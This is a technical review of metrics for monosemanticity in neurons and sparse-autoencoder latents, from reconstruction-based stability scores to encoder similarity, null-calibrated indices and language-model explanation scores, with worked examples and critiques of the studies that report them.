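Hu and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether the units of a representation are well defined. They evaluated a set of units in two ways that don't involve meaning, then used the judged score to test whether well-defined units also have clearer meanings.

*Fidelity* is how well the units reconstruct the model's activations. With a for an activation vector, â for its reconstruction and ā for the average activation vector, it is

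R² = 1 − Σ‖a − â‖² / Σ‖a − ā‖²

where the sums run over all the inputs. A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means that the units do no better than always guessing the average.

*Stability* is based on their condition for distinguishable units, μ < 1/(2K − 1), which limits the overlap μ between directions when up to K are active. The overlap between directions dᵢ and dⱼ is |dᵢᵀ(DDᵀ)⁻¹dⱼ|, where D is the matrix of all the directions. Stretching the activation space and adjusting the later weights to compensate would change an ordinary inner product but not this quantity.

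One unusual pair of directions or one unusually busy token would be enough to break the condition. Hu and colleagues therefore ask how much of the data can satisfy it. For a fraction q, let K_q be the number of active units that a share q of inputs does not exceed, and let μ_q be the overlap that a share q of pairs does not exceed. Stability is the largest q for which

μ_q < 1/(2K_q − 1)

For example, suppose 90% of inputs have at most 20 active latents and 90% of pairs overlap by at most 0.02. The limit is 1/39, or about 0.026, so the condition holds at q = 0.90. If 95% of inputs have at most 30 active latents and 95% of pairs overlap by at most 0.03, the limit is 1/59, or about 0.017, so the condition fails at q = 0.95. Stability is then between 0.90 and 0.95.

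A model's own neurons have high fidelity, since they involve no approximation, but low stability. Autoencoders vary. These are the averages over six layers of Gemma-2-2B on Wikipedia text, multiplied by 100:

| Autoencoder | Fidelity | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 75.5 | 85.6 |
| TopK, 50 active latents | 88.7 | 39.3 |
| TopK, 20 active latents | 79.6 | 84.9 |
| JumpReLU | 94.9 | 98.4 |
| BiJumpReLU | 97.3 | 99.8 |

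Hu and colleagues propose BiJumpReLU, which gives each latent a positive and a negative threshold and sets the values between them to zero, so a latent can be active with either sign. They reason that a direction and its opposite are equally good candidates for a unit. A latent with two signs could also represent a different concept with each sign, as in h = x₁ − x₂, which is one reason to check its meaning separately.

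The two TopK rows show how much stability depends on sparsity. With exactly 50 latents active on every token, K_q is always 50, so stability is the share of pairs that overlap by less than 1/99. With 20 active latents, the limit rises to 1/39 and stability more than doubles.

Hu and colleagues compared stability with meaning for five autoencoder designs in eight settings, each pairing a model with a dataset. Of the 40 combinations, 30 were from language models and 10 from image generators. The average judged score for each language combination was based on 60 latents, ten from each of six layers. The rank correlation between stability and the judged score was 0.71 across all 40 combinations, 0.74 for the Wikipedia combinations, 0.79 for Wikidata and 0.95 for the image generators. Within individual settings, it ranged from 0.37 to 0.93.

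The language-model judge is unlikely to have created the correlation, because it also appears in the image generators, where people gave all the scores. But the 40 combinations reuse the same five designs, so they are not independent tests. A design that did well on both measures everywhere would contribute eight points to the correlation. Sparsity could also explain part of the correlation. Having fewer active latents raises stability by definition, and it may separately make each latent's activating set narrower and easier to describe. Comparing autoencoders with the same number of active latents but different overlaps between their directions would help separate these explanations.

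## Measures from concept labels, activation distributions and similarity

The semantic-consistency score depends on a threshold, and it treats every value above that threshold alike. Other measures take the size of each activation into account, and some replace class labels with a comparison of the inputs themselves. They differ in what they need and in what they take a single meaning to be:

| Measure | What it needs | What a high score means | Tested on |
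|---|---|---|---|
| Concept separability | inputs labelled with several concepts | the dimension's value tells the concepts apart | language models |
| Feature Monosemanticity Score | inputs with and without one concept | one latent detects the concept, and other latents add little | language models |
| MonoSemanticity score | a second network that compares inputs | the inputs that activate the dimension are alike | image encoders |
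| Tversky score | only the autoencoder and some inputs | inputs that activate the latent also activate the same other latents | image encoders |
| Polysemanticity Index | class labels and a network that compares images with text | the strongest inputs form distinct groups, so the dimension is polysemantic | an image classifier |

### Two ranges on one neuron

Suppose a neuron's values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 on cooking texts and between 4 and 5 on legal texts, and the two kinds of text are equally common. The neuron's semantic-consistency score is then 0.5 at a threshold of 0 and 1 at a threshold of 2. The neuron is polysemantic if judged only by which texts activate it, but its value is enough to tell which kind of text the model is reading.

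Fereidouni and colleagues argue that a neuron like this may still count as monosemantic, and they propose a score that gives it full marks. For k concepts, let fᵢ be the distribution of the neuron's values on inputs with concept i, and let M be the average of these distributions. The separability score is

D = √( [H(M) − (1/k) Σᵢ H(fᵢ)] / log₂ k )

where H is entropy, a measure in bits of how uncertain a value drawn from a distribution is. The part in square brackets is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If the concepts are equally common, it equals the number of bits that the neuron's value provides about which concept is present. It can't exceed log₂ k, so D runs from 0 to 1.

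The entropy of an even spread over a range is the logarithm of the range's width. In the example, each range has a width of 1, so both entropies are log₂ 1 = 0. The average of the two distributions, M, is spread evenly over a total width of 2, so its entropy is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. With two concepts, log₂ k is also 1, so D = 1.

The score does not depend on where the ranges are. A neuron with values of 4–5 on cooking and 9–10 on law would also get a 1, although it is strongly active on both. The simplest case of superposition, h = x₁ − x₂, would get a 1 too if every passage were about either law or cooking, even though it mixes two concepts.

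With more concepts, D can be lower for a neuron that detects one concept than for a neuron that responds to all of them. Suppose there are ten topics, and a neuron has high values on law and the same distribution of low values on the other nine. Its value distinguishes only legal texts from the rest, which provides 0.47 bits of information out of a possible 3.32, so D is 0.38. A neuron with a separate range of values for each of the ten topics gets 1. The law detector would also get 1 if it were completely inactive on the other topics, because Fereidouni and colleagues assign that score whenever all of a neuron's activations come from one concept.

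If "monosemantic" means standing for one concept, the neuron with values of 0–1 on cooking and 4–5 on law shouldn't count, because it carries information about both. The best argument for counting it is that the cooking values are weak enough for later layers to ignore, but D can't support that argument because it gives the same score when both ranges are high. "Separable" describes the neuron more accurately, and separability is still useful to someone who wants to remove one concept and keep the other.

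### Suppressing part of a range

Fereidouni and colleagues measured separability in Gemma-2-2B and DeepSeek-R1, using five labelled datasets. These are the average scores for a layer of Gemma and for two sparse autoencoders with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents:

| Dataset | Concepts | Model | SAE, 16,000 | SAE, 65,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 4 | 0.343 | 0.539 | 0.600 |
| News topics | 4 | 0.366 | 0.650 | 0.709 |
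| Emotions | 6 | 0.322 | 0.431 | 0.446 |
| Encyclopedia categories | 14 | 0.405 | 0.621 | 0.680 |
| Named entities | 7 | 0.308 | 0.581 | 0.621 |

The latents score higher on every dataset, but MLP neurons would have been a harder test than the "neurons" in the model column. Those are components of the layer's hidden state, normally residual-stream coordinates. The residual stream has no axes preferred by design, so low scores are expected.

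As with semantic consistency, rare activation can raise a latent's score. A latent that activates on a single input automatically scores 1. One that activates on five inputs per concept will often look separable, because distributions estimated from so few values hardly overlap, whatever the concepts are. Wider autoencoders tend to have more rarely active latents, so this may explain part of the gain from 16,000 to 65,000 latents. Recomputing the scores with shuffled labels would show how much of the gain it explains.

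A cruder count shows a difference in the same direction. For each part of speech, Fereidouni and colleagues listed the 80 dimensions with the highest average activation. All four parts of speech shared about 38% of the listed dimensions in the model, compared with about 18% in the smaller autoencoder.

They then tested whether separability helps when someone tries to remove a concept. *Full masking* sets the dimensions most active on the concept to zero. Partial methods only weaken them. The one that Fereidouni and colleagues propose, attenuation via posterior probabilities (APP), multiplies a value x by

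1 − fᵢ(x) / Σₘ fₘ(x)

where i is the concept to remove. The fraction is the probability that x came from concept i, if all concepts are equally likely. Values more than 2.5 standard deviations from the concept's average stay as they are. To remove law from the example neuron, APP would change a value of 4.6 to zero and leave a value of 0.5 alone. Full masking would erase both.

The score for a removal was the loss of accuracy on the target concept minus the average loss on the other concepts. A second score used the model's confidence instead of its accuracy. Four autoencoders, five datasets and two scores gave 40 comparisons between an autoencoder and Gemma itself. The autoencoder did better in 38 of them under APP, but in only 19 under full masking. On news topics, APP had an accuracy score of 0.601 with the 65,000-latent autoencoder in the table and 0.347 on the model's own dimensions.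 Full masking of the same autoencoder scored 0 on parts of speech, which means it damaged the other parts of speech as much, on average, as the target.

This is good evidence that autoencoders allow more selective edits if the edits are gentle, but weaker evidence that separate ranges are the reason. AURA, an earlier partial method, multiplies all of a neuron's values by one factor that depends on how well the neuron detects the concept. It ignores ranges, yet the autoencoders did better with it in all 40 comparisons. APP's clearest advantage was that it did the least damage to the model's general ability to predict text.

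Across models and datasets, a layer's separability correlated with the selectivity of removal at 0.771 for partial methods and 0.657 for full masking. Full masking can't make use of separate ranges, so much of the correlation probably has another source. The pooled data include both autoencoders and unmodified models, and any consistent difference between the two would contribute to the correlation.

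### How many latents a concept takes

In *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity*, Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) start from a concept and look for the latent that best detects it. They use decision trees, which classify inputs through a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether latent 212's activation is above 3. Training selects the most informative latent for the first test.

Let a₀ be the accuracy of that first question alone. Remove the latent, train a new tree, and let a₁ be the accuracy of its first question. Let bᵢ be the accuracy of the original tree after i steps of adding latents, up to the step n at which it is almost perfect. For one concept, the Feature Monosemanticity Score is

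local = 2(a₀ − a₁)

global = 1 − (1/n) Σᵢ (bᵢ − a₀)

score = a₀ × (local + global) / 2

The local part is high if no other latent can replace the best one, and the global part is high if adding latents doesn't help. With equal numbers of inputs with and without the concept, guessing is right half the time, so a perfect latent with no substitutes has a₀ = 1 and a₁ = 0.5. Both parts and the score are then 1.

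If no latent carries any information about the concept, the score is 0.25 rather than 0, because every accuracy is 0.5, the local part is 0 and the global part is 1. A representation that contains the concept can score lower. If the best latent alone is no better than guessing, but accuracy climbs steadily to 100% as latents are added, the average gain is about 0.25 and the score is about 0.19.

Härle and colleagues compared two autoencoders trained on Llama-3-8B, a standard one and a *guided* one with an extra training objective that tied one latent to each labelled concept.

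| Concept | Standard | Guided |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic text | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Shakespearean style | 0.28 | 0.57 |
| Private information (24 types) | 0.28 | 0.62 |
| Average | 0.27 | 0.52 |

The standard autoencoder's latents were informative, even though its score of 0.27 is barely above the score for having no information. Its best latent was 70% accurate on average, compared with 86% for the guided autoencoder. The score was low mainly because the second-best latent was nearly as accurate as the best, which left the local part of the score at 0.02. Matching the accuracy of one guided latent took 41 standard latents on average, and more than 750 for usernames, telephone numbers and IP addresses (which identify computers on a network).

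Guided training used labels for the same concepts that the test then scored. The experiment shows that labels can make an autoencoder represent a concept in a single latent, which is useful when labels are available. It doesn't show that the standard latents each had several meanings. An autoencoder with separate latents for insults, threats and profanity would score badly on "toxic text" even if each latent were monosemantic. Härle and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for their own toxicity result. The standard autoencoder also kept 2,048 of its 24,576 latents active on every token, compared with 93 to 285 in the Gemma autoencoders, which probably makes it more likely to spread a concept across several latents.

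Duplicate latents also lower the score. If two latents both detect a concept perfectly, the concept is still perfectly detectable after one is removed, and the score is 0.5. In this respect, the score measures whether a concept has only one latent rather than whether that latent has only one meaning.

A latent's other meanings lower its score only if they occur in the dataset. The Shakespeare dataset contrasts original lines with modern versions, so a latent that activated on both Shakespeare and HTTP requests could still score 1. The neuron with two ranges could score 1 for both law and cooking on a dataset of only those topics, because a single threshold separates them.

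Models with higher monosemanticity scores were easier to control, but the improvement was not proportional. The project page for *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity* reports a success rate that combines a classifier's result for the concept with a rating of the language. This rate rose from 0.95 to 0.98 for reducing toxicity. For private information, it rose from 0.47 to 0.53, although the monosemanticity score more than doubled.

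### Similar inputs, according to an encoder

Labels cover only the concepts that somebody thought of in advance. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, avoid them by asking how similar the activating inputs are. Their measure, the MonoSemanticity score, uses a separate pretrained network, the *encoder*, to turn every image into a vector. The similarity sₙₘ of images n and m is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. The dimension's value on each image, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, is ãₙ. The score is an average of the similarities, weighted by how strongly both images activate the dimension:

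score = Σ ãₙãₘsₙₘ / Σ ãₙãₘ

where both sums run over all pairs of different images. (The paper's printed formula divides by the number of pairs instead, but its text describes a weighted average. Scores close to 1 for dimensions active on few images require one.)

Suppose a neuron has rescaled values of 1 on two photographs of parrots and 0.1 on a photograph of a ruler. The parrots have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0 to the ruler. The weights are 1 for the pair of parrots and 0.1 for each of the two pairs that include the ruler, so the score is 0.9/1.2 = 0.75. If the ruler also had a value of 1, the score would be 0.3.

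Weak activations therefore matter less than they do with a low threshold. If someone applied the formula to the neuron for cooking and law, 81% of the weight would fall on pairs of legal texts, and the neuron would score almost as well as a pure law detector. Nobody has reported that test. Pach and colleagues computed all their scores on images and list text as future work.

They trained autoencoders on the image half of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, and used another image model, DINOv2, as the encoder. In each layer they tested, the best of CLIP's own neurons scored 0.01. When an autoencoder had no more latents than the layer had dimensions, its best latent scored between 0.57 and 0.86, depending on the layer and the design. With 64 times as many latents, the best score was 1.00 in every layer.

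The highest score tends to rise with the number of candidates, and a latent active on just two nearly identical photographs would score close to 1, so the full distribution is more informative. In the last layer, about 90% of the latents in the same-sized autoencoder scored higher than CLIP's own neurons. Scores improved as the autoencoder grew to four times the original width, then fell. At 64 times, the typical latent scored lower than in the smallest autoencoder, although the total number of high-scoring latents still increased.

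The 0.01 for ordinary neurons is close to a floor, much like the 1% semantic consistency of ordinary contrastive features. If a neuron's values form a bell curve, most images have rescaled values near the middle, so nearly every pair gets substantial weight. The few dozen images that activate the neuron most strongly hardly affect the score, which ends up near the average similarity of the whole dataset.

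To check the score against human judgment, Pach and colleagues showed people the 16 top images for each of two neurons and asked which set looked more similar and focused on the same thing. They collected answers to 1,000 questions from 71 people. The majority picked the higher-scoring neuron 79.0% of the time. This rate ranged from 55.7% when the scores differed by less than 0.1 to 93.5% when they differed by 0.8 to 0.9. The result is good evidence that the score measures how alike the top images look. It gives little evidence about weaker activations, which people didn't see, or about broad concepts. A neuron for "animals" would activate on fish and on horses, which both the encoder and the participants would rate as less alike than two koalas.

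### The encoder's share of the score

Similarity in an encoder depends partly on the encoder's geometry. Some encoders are *anisotropic*, meaning that their vectors crowd into a narrow range of directions, so that even unrelated images have a high cosine. Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, measured the average cosine between images from Mini-ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 100 classes:

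| Encoder | Average cosine |
|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.52 |
| BLIP2 | 0.33 |
| DINOv3 | 0.07 |

A dimension that activated on random images would score about 0.52 with CLIP as the encoder and about 0.07 with DINOv3. Real latents also scored highest with CLIP, then BLIP2, then DINOv3. A score of 0.6 is therefore only 17% of the way from the average cosine to 1 with CLIP, but 57% of the way with DINOv3. Rescaling scores in this way would remove the difference in chance levels, but it wouldn't show which encoder better measures how alike two images are.

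The choice of encoder is harmless if a study uses one encoder throughout and only ranks dimensions, but it matters when the encoder changes along with the model under test. In their main comparison, Filus and Pokuciński used each model as the encoder for its own autoencoders, and CLIP scored highest every time.

### Similarity without an encoder

They propose a score that needs neither labels nor an encoder, based on a theory of similarity by the psychologist Amos Tversky. In that theory, two things are alike if they have many features in common and few that belong to only one of them. Here the features are the autoencoder's own latents. Let Bₙ be the set of latents active on image n, where "active" means above the latent's average value in training. The similarity of images n and m is

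|Bₙ ∩ Bₘ| / ( |Bₙ ∩ Bₘ| + α|Bₙ \ Bₘ| + β|Bₘ \ Bₙ| )

The first term counts the latents active on both images, and each of the other two counts the latents active on only one of them. Filus and Pokuciński set α and β to 1. If two images each have ten active latents and share four, the similarity is 4/(4 + 6 + 6) = 0.25. A latent's score is the average similarity over pairs of images in its activating set, estimated from up to 1,000 random pairs.

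The assumption is that a concept tends to appear in similar contexts. Images that activate a latent for bird wings will often activate latents for beaks and feathers too, while images that activate a mixed latent should have less in common. But a latent for a concept that appears in many settings, such as the colour red, would score badly even if it responded only to that concept. And if several latents activated on the same mix of contracts and recipes, they would raise one another's scores. Filus and Pokuciński recognise this second problem and suggest checking how much the model's own vectors vary across the inputs that activate each latent.

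Using the average as a threshold also removes weak activations. For the neuron that covers cooking and law, the average is 2.5, so the calculation would include only the legal texts.

The number of active latents directly affects the score. Any two images in a latent's activating set share at least that latent, so if each image has ten active latents, their similarity is at least 1/19, or about 0.05. With 64 active latents, the minimum is 1/127, or about 0.008. Filus and Pokuciński found clearly higher scores for one autoencoder design when only ten latents were active, but the higher minimum may account for some of that difference.

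They compared their score with the MonoSemanticity score, latent by latent, in 18 autoencoders for each of the three models. These are the rank correlations:

| Model | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| BLIP2 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| CLIP | 0.22 | 0.90 |

The correlations for CLIP varied with sparsity. They were between 0.78 and 0.90 with 64 active latents, as good as for DINOv3, but between 0.22 and 0.54 with ten. The paper attributes the weaker agreement for CLIP to anisotropy, which can't be the whole explanation because CLIP's geometry was the same in all 18 cases. Also, if anisotropy added the same amount to every similarity, it wouldn't change the ranking of latents.

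Last, they trained a linear classifier on each autoencoder's latents, deleted the latents with the largest weights for a class, and measured how much accuracy on that class fell. It fell more for autoencoders with higher average scores, as expected if each class depends on a few specialised latents. When they deleted four latents, the correlation between score and accuracy drop with CLIP was 0.864 for the Tversky score and 0.653 for the MonoSemanticity score. With DINOv3, the correlations were 0.876 and 0.893 respectively. When they deleted 32 latents from the CLIP autoencoders, neither score correlated significantly with the drop. Sparsity may again explain part of the link between score and accuracy drop, since deleting one of ten active latents removes more than deleting one of 64.

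All of these results come from images. The Tversky formula would work on text unchanged, but tokens from the same document often share a topic, language and style, so chance similarity could be high.

### Clusters and chance levels

The Polysemanticity Index, unlike these scores, includes its own estimate of what chance would produce. Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, designed it to find neurons whose most strongly activating inputs fall into several distinct groups. They applied it only to ResNet-50, an image classifier, and treated its channels as neurons.

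For each channel they take the 50 image patches that activate it most, convert them into vectors with CLIP, and sort the vectors into between two and five clusters. They then calculate three quantities:

- S, the silhouette coefficient, which compares each patch's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other one;
- Q, the normalised mutual information between the clusters and the images' class labels, which is 1 if they match perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated;
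- D, the gap between the best and second-best matching text descriptions of a cluster, averaged over clusters.

To calibrate each quantity, they recalculate it 20 times on data altered to remove the structure in question. This produces a *null distribution* with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The raw value x becomes

x̂ = 1 / (1 + e^(−(x − μ)/σ))

which is 0.5 at chance level and 0.88 at two standard deviations above it. The index is the product ŜQ̂D̂. A channel at chance on all three has an index of 0.125, and one that is two standard deviations above chance on all three has 0.68.

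The null distribution for Q comes from shuffling the cluster assignments, which breaks any link with the class labels and changes nothing else. The semantic-consistency and separability scores lack this kind of control. For S, Gupta and Kumar describe rotating all the vectors at random. Rotation preserves every distance and therefore the silhouette coefficient, so this null distribution can't represent an absence of clusters. Yet they report that S alone distinguishes the last block's channels from the null data perfectly. Either the procedure they ran differed from the one they describe, or something other than cluster structure produced the result.

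Overall, the index separated real channels from null data with an AUROC of 0.987 in the last block and 0.940 in the one before. (The running text gives 0.599 for the last block, which contradicts the table and the "approximately 0.99" in the introduction.) AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen real channel scores above a randomly chosen null one. So nearly every channel scores above chance, presumably including those with one meaning. One of the paper's examples is a channel that activates consistently on dog faces. Its patches could still cluster by breed or pose, and clusters by breed would match the class labels.

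The third quantity was meant to exclude such cases, but its formula does not compare clusters with each other. Two clusters that both clearly match "dog" and nothing else would still get a high D. A better test of distinctness would check whether the clusters' best descriptions differ.

Gupta and Kumar also found higher scores in the last block than in the one before it, and concluded that polysemanticity increases with depth. Channels in the earlier block tend to respond to textures and simple patterns, and those in the last block to objects and their parts. The class labels and most of the text descriptions name objects, so the index detects groups better in the last block.

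They checked the clusters by pasting patches into images. For ten high-scoring channels, replacing the strongest patch with another from the same cluster raised the activation by 0.15 on average. Replacing it with a patch from the channel's other cluster lowered the activation significantly. They take this as evidence that the clusters cause the channel's activity. But a polysemantic channel should respond strongly to both clusters, since both consist of patches that activated it most. Perhaps the pasted patches clashed with their new surroundings. If not, the result suggests the channels were less evenly divided between two meanings than their scores imply.

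The rankings are also unstable. The ranking of channels based on 40 patches correlated at only about 0.42 with the ranking based on 50. When Gupta and Kumar replaced the CLIP text encoder with another, the old and new D scores correlated at about 0.21. Because the index uses only the strongest inputs, it would also miss both the recipes of latent 212 and the cooking texts of the neuron with two ranges.

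## Measures from written explanations

An *explanation score* measures how well a short written description of a dimension predicts its activations on unseen inputs. Computing it requires a language model that can read the texts that activate the dimension, but no labelled classes or encoder. Researchers developed it on language models, so all the experiments below use text.

### From activating texts to a score

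The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model over a large body of text and collect the passages on which the dimension's value is highest.
2. Show some of them to a language model, the *explainer*, which writes a description of what activates the dimension.
3. Give a *judge*, which is often the same language model, the description and some new passages, and ask it to predict the dimension's values on them.
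4. Compare the predictions with the real values.

Suppose the explainer sees only the strongest activations of latent 212, all of them on contracts, and writes "legal obligations". A second explainer sees some weaker activations too and writes "contracts or recipes". The judge rates five new passages from 0 to 10:

| New passage | Real value | Predicted from "legal obligations" | Predicted from "contracts or recipes" |
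|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Lease | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| Recipe | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| News report | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Poem | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the score is the correlation between predicted and real values, "legal obligations" gets 0.84 even though it omits the recipes, and "contracts or recipes" gets 0.96 even though it names two unrelated concepts.

### GPT-4 on the neurons of GPT-2

The method dates from May 2023, when Bills, Cammarata and colleagues used GPT-4 to describe every MLP neuron in GPT-2 XL and to score the descriptions (*Language models can explain neurons in language models*). According to OpenAI's summary, over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons (about 0.3%) had a description that scored at least 0.8. The vast majority of descriptions scored poorly, and most of the well-explained neurons were "not very interesting".

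The share of neurons that were monosemantic could differ from 0.3%, because a low score has several possible causes. The neuron may have many meanings, but OpenAI also suggests that it might represent a single concept that people don't understand or have no word for. The explainer may also have written a poor description. GPT-4 wrote worse descriptions than people did, and average scores rose with the ability of the explainer. Asking GPT-4 for possible counterexamples and then revising the description also raised scores.

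From the start, people were inclined to read high scores as a sign of monosemanticity, though a high score does not establish it. The notes to OpenAI's published code, as reproduced by the open-source software catalogue Ecosyste.ms, link to a list titled "Neurons that score high on random, possibly monosemantic?"

Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, applied a stricter test to the same descriptions. They treated each description as a claim that the neuron activates on all texts that refer to a concept and on no others. They report that even the descriptions in which GPT-4 was most confident had high error rates, and that the neurons had little or no causal effect of the kind described. A description can therefore predict a neuron's strongest activations well without accurately describing when the neuron activates.

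### Three ways to score a prediction

Judges have become more capable since 2023, but the result also depends on what they have to predict.

The simplest test of a written explanation is whether it correctly predicts if the dimension activates on a passage. Zhang and Wang's latent for Socrates and Los Angeles is active so rarely that a random sample may contain no activations, in which case even predictions based on the wrong description, "mentions of Napoleon", would all be correct. If a latent is active on nearly all text, a random sample may contain no inactive cases, so it can't show that a description is too broad.

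A tester can avoid the first problem by deliberately including passages on which the latent activates, as long as these aren't only the ones that activate it most strongly. But yes-or-no answers don't capture the size of an activation, so they can't distinguish a latent that responds strongly to contracts and weakly to recipes from one that does the opposite.

Bills and colleagues' method requires predicting the size of each activation on a scale of ten equal bins up to the dimension's maximum. This works badly when the maximum is an outlier. If a dimension reaches 100 on one passage and stays below 10 on everything else, all its ordinary activations fall into the lowest bin along with the zeros.

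Zhang and Wang's method, Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation (DAME), instead gives the judge a description and asks it to rank three passages, one each from groups with high, middle and low activations. The groups come from the latent's own range of values, so one outlier has little effect. The score is the share of 20 such rankings that the judge gets entirely right. Three passages have six possible orders, so guessing gives about 17%.

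The effect on the Socrates and Los Angeles latent is easy to calculate under some simplifying assumptions. Say that the two names are equally common among the high and middle passages, that the low passages contain neither, and that the judge guesses whenever the description doesn't separate two passages. The chance of a correct order is then:

| High passage | Middle passage | Described as "Socrates" | Described as "Socrates or Los Angeles" |
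|---|---|---|---|
| Socrates | Socrates | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Socrates | Los Angeles | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Los Angeles | Socrates | 0 | 1/2 |
| Los Angeles | Los Angeles | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| **Average** | | **0.29** | **0.50** |

A description that leaves out Los Angeles now scores lower. However, even the complete description gets the order right only half the time, because it gives no reason to rank one mention above another. The same limit would apply to a perfectly monosemantic latent that had about the same value whenever its concept appeared. DAME therefore rewards descriptions of what makes an activation stronger or weaker, which is different from how many concepts the latent has.

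Zhang and Wang compared the three approaches on 80 synthetic latents. Each latent had a correct description and a false one that swapped the inputs with high and middle values, so the two descriptions agreed about when the latent was active and differed only about how strongly. Ranking scored the correct description higher for all 80 latents, binned magnitude for 67, and yes-or-no methods for at most 22. The test nearly guarantees the low yes-or-no result, because a yes-or-no question cannot detect the swap. The difference between ranking and binned magnitude is more informative. Neither comparison tests whether a method can distinguish a latent that represents one concept from a latent that represents two.

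DAME's usual configuration also excludes rare latents. It looks for activations in 50 batches of 32 sequences, each 16 tokens long, and keeps only latents that activate on at least 80 of these 1,600 sequences. A latent active on 0.01% of tokens would activate two or three times in that much text. DAME would drop the Socrates and Los Angeles latent before it reached the judge.

For the latents that remain, the explainer receives the 20 sequences with the highest values, which the questions exclude. Mistral-7B, a small open model, was both explainer and judge in the main experiments. Zhang and Wang also tried GPT-5.6 Sol in each role on six autoencoders. On average, the results matched their main finding that the most influential latents score slightly lower than the rest. They expect such comparisons to be more reliable than the scores themselves, which would change with a better judge.

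### Explainable is not the same as monosemantic

The main objection to using these scores as measures of monosemanticity is that none of them shows how many concepts a latent activates on. If a latent activates only on contracts, recipes, Socrates, Los Angeles and Korean text, an eight-word description listing those five things will predict its activations about as well as any description could.

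Zhang and Wang make this point about their own method. They write the contribution of a description e as the improvement over a prediction made without it:

lift(e) = average of s(prediction from e, real value) − average of s(uninformed prediction, real value)

Here s is any rule that gives better predictions a higher score, such as yes-or-no, binned or ranked scoring, and the averages are taken over unseen passages. A positive lift means that the description carries information about the latent's behaviour. The formula is the same whether e names one concept or five, so Zhang and Wang treat a positive lift as evidence relevant to monosemanticity but not as proof.

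A high explanation score is still some evidence that a dimension is monosemantic, mainly because an explainer that looks for one common theme will often describe a mixed dimension vaguely or incompletely, and that description will score badly. But this depends on a weakness of the explainer. A better one would list all of the dimension's triggers, and the score would rise although the dimension hadn't changed. Explanation scores may therefore become worse evidence of monosemanticity as explainers improve.

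Some researchers nevertheless treat a high interpretability score as equivalent to monosemanticity. In *Beyond Redundancy*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2025) designed a sparse autoencoder made of many small networks, called experts, only a few of which process each token. They tested it on GPT-2 with an automated interpretability score. They say that a language model reads the passages that activate a latent most strongly and judges whether a new passage fits the same meaning. They write that a high score means the latent represents a single coherent concept, "which is the definition of high monosemanticity".

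Their autoencoder scored higher than three alternatives at every level of activation. This suggests that its latents are easier to explain, but a latent can be easy to explain without being monosemantic. If a latent's strongest examples include passages about both travel and boxing, a judge that has seen them can correctly accept a new passage about either. Scores also rose at higher levels of activation for every autoencoder. Xu and colleagues expected this because a strict threshold keeps only a latent's clearest examples. Such a threshold can also hide a latent's other meanings, as it did for latent 212.

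When they examined single latents by hand, they instead looked for one concept shared by the five tokens that activated a latent most, and labelled the latent polysemantic if they found none. Of the eight latents most active on the word "apples" in one sentence, seven got labels such as "fruits", "plural nouns" and "Apple/ios", and one was labelled polysemantic. This check has weaknesses, such as relying on only five tokens, but it does at least test for a single concept.

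Scores can also be high when the model has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models and on copies with randomised weights. The usual metrics often failed to distinguish the two. One possible reason is that even a random transformer gives different tokens different vectors, so an autoencoder could find latents for particular words, which would be easy to describe and arguably monosemantic. If so, the scores may be accurate about the latents, but they are poor evidence of what the model learned in training.

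### Several descriptions for one dimension

One description can hide several concepts, so another approach is to write several descriptions and see how different they are. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) does this in three steps, using the Polysemantic Feature Identification and Scoring Method (PRISM).

In one method, researchers run a model on 512-token excerpts from C4, a large collection of web text, and take 1,000 excerpts from the top 1% by a dimension's average value. An embedding model turns each excerpt into a vector, and a clustering algorithm sorts the vectors into five groups. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a language model from Google, then reads the 20 strongest excerpts in each group, with the most active words marked, and describes what they share.

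The polysemanticity score compares the five descriptions with one another. The embedding model turns them into vectors s₁ to s₅, and the score is the average cosine over the ten possible pairs:

similarity = (1/10) Σ cos(sᵢ, sⱼ), with i < j

Lower similarity between a dimension's descriptions suggests that the dimension is more polysemantic. For one dimension, nearly all of the five descriptions mentioned units of time, which suggests a single concept. OpenAI had labelled neuron 3815 in layer 47 of GPT-2 XL "possibly monosemantic", but its descriptions included quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles before nouns. That looks like a mixture, although phrases such as "an hour" and "a dozen" would fit both the first and third descriptions.

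Different descriptions are informative only if they are correct. To check them, Kopf and colleagues feed the model texts generated to match each description and compare the dimension's values with its values on ordinary text. The AUC is the probability that a matching text activates the dimension more than an ordinary one does. They tested neurons and latents from early, middle and late layers:

| Dimensions | PRISM, best of five | PRISM, average of five | Earlier method, one description |
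|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 Small, SAE latents | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma Scope, SAE latents | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

The earlier method is Bills and colleagues' for GPT-2 XL and Output-Centric for the other models. Output-Centric uses a dimension's effect on the model's output.

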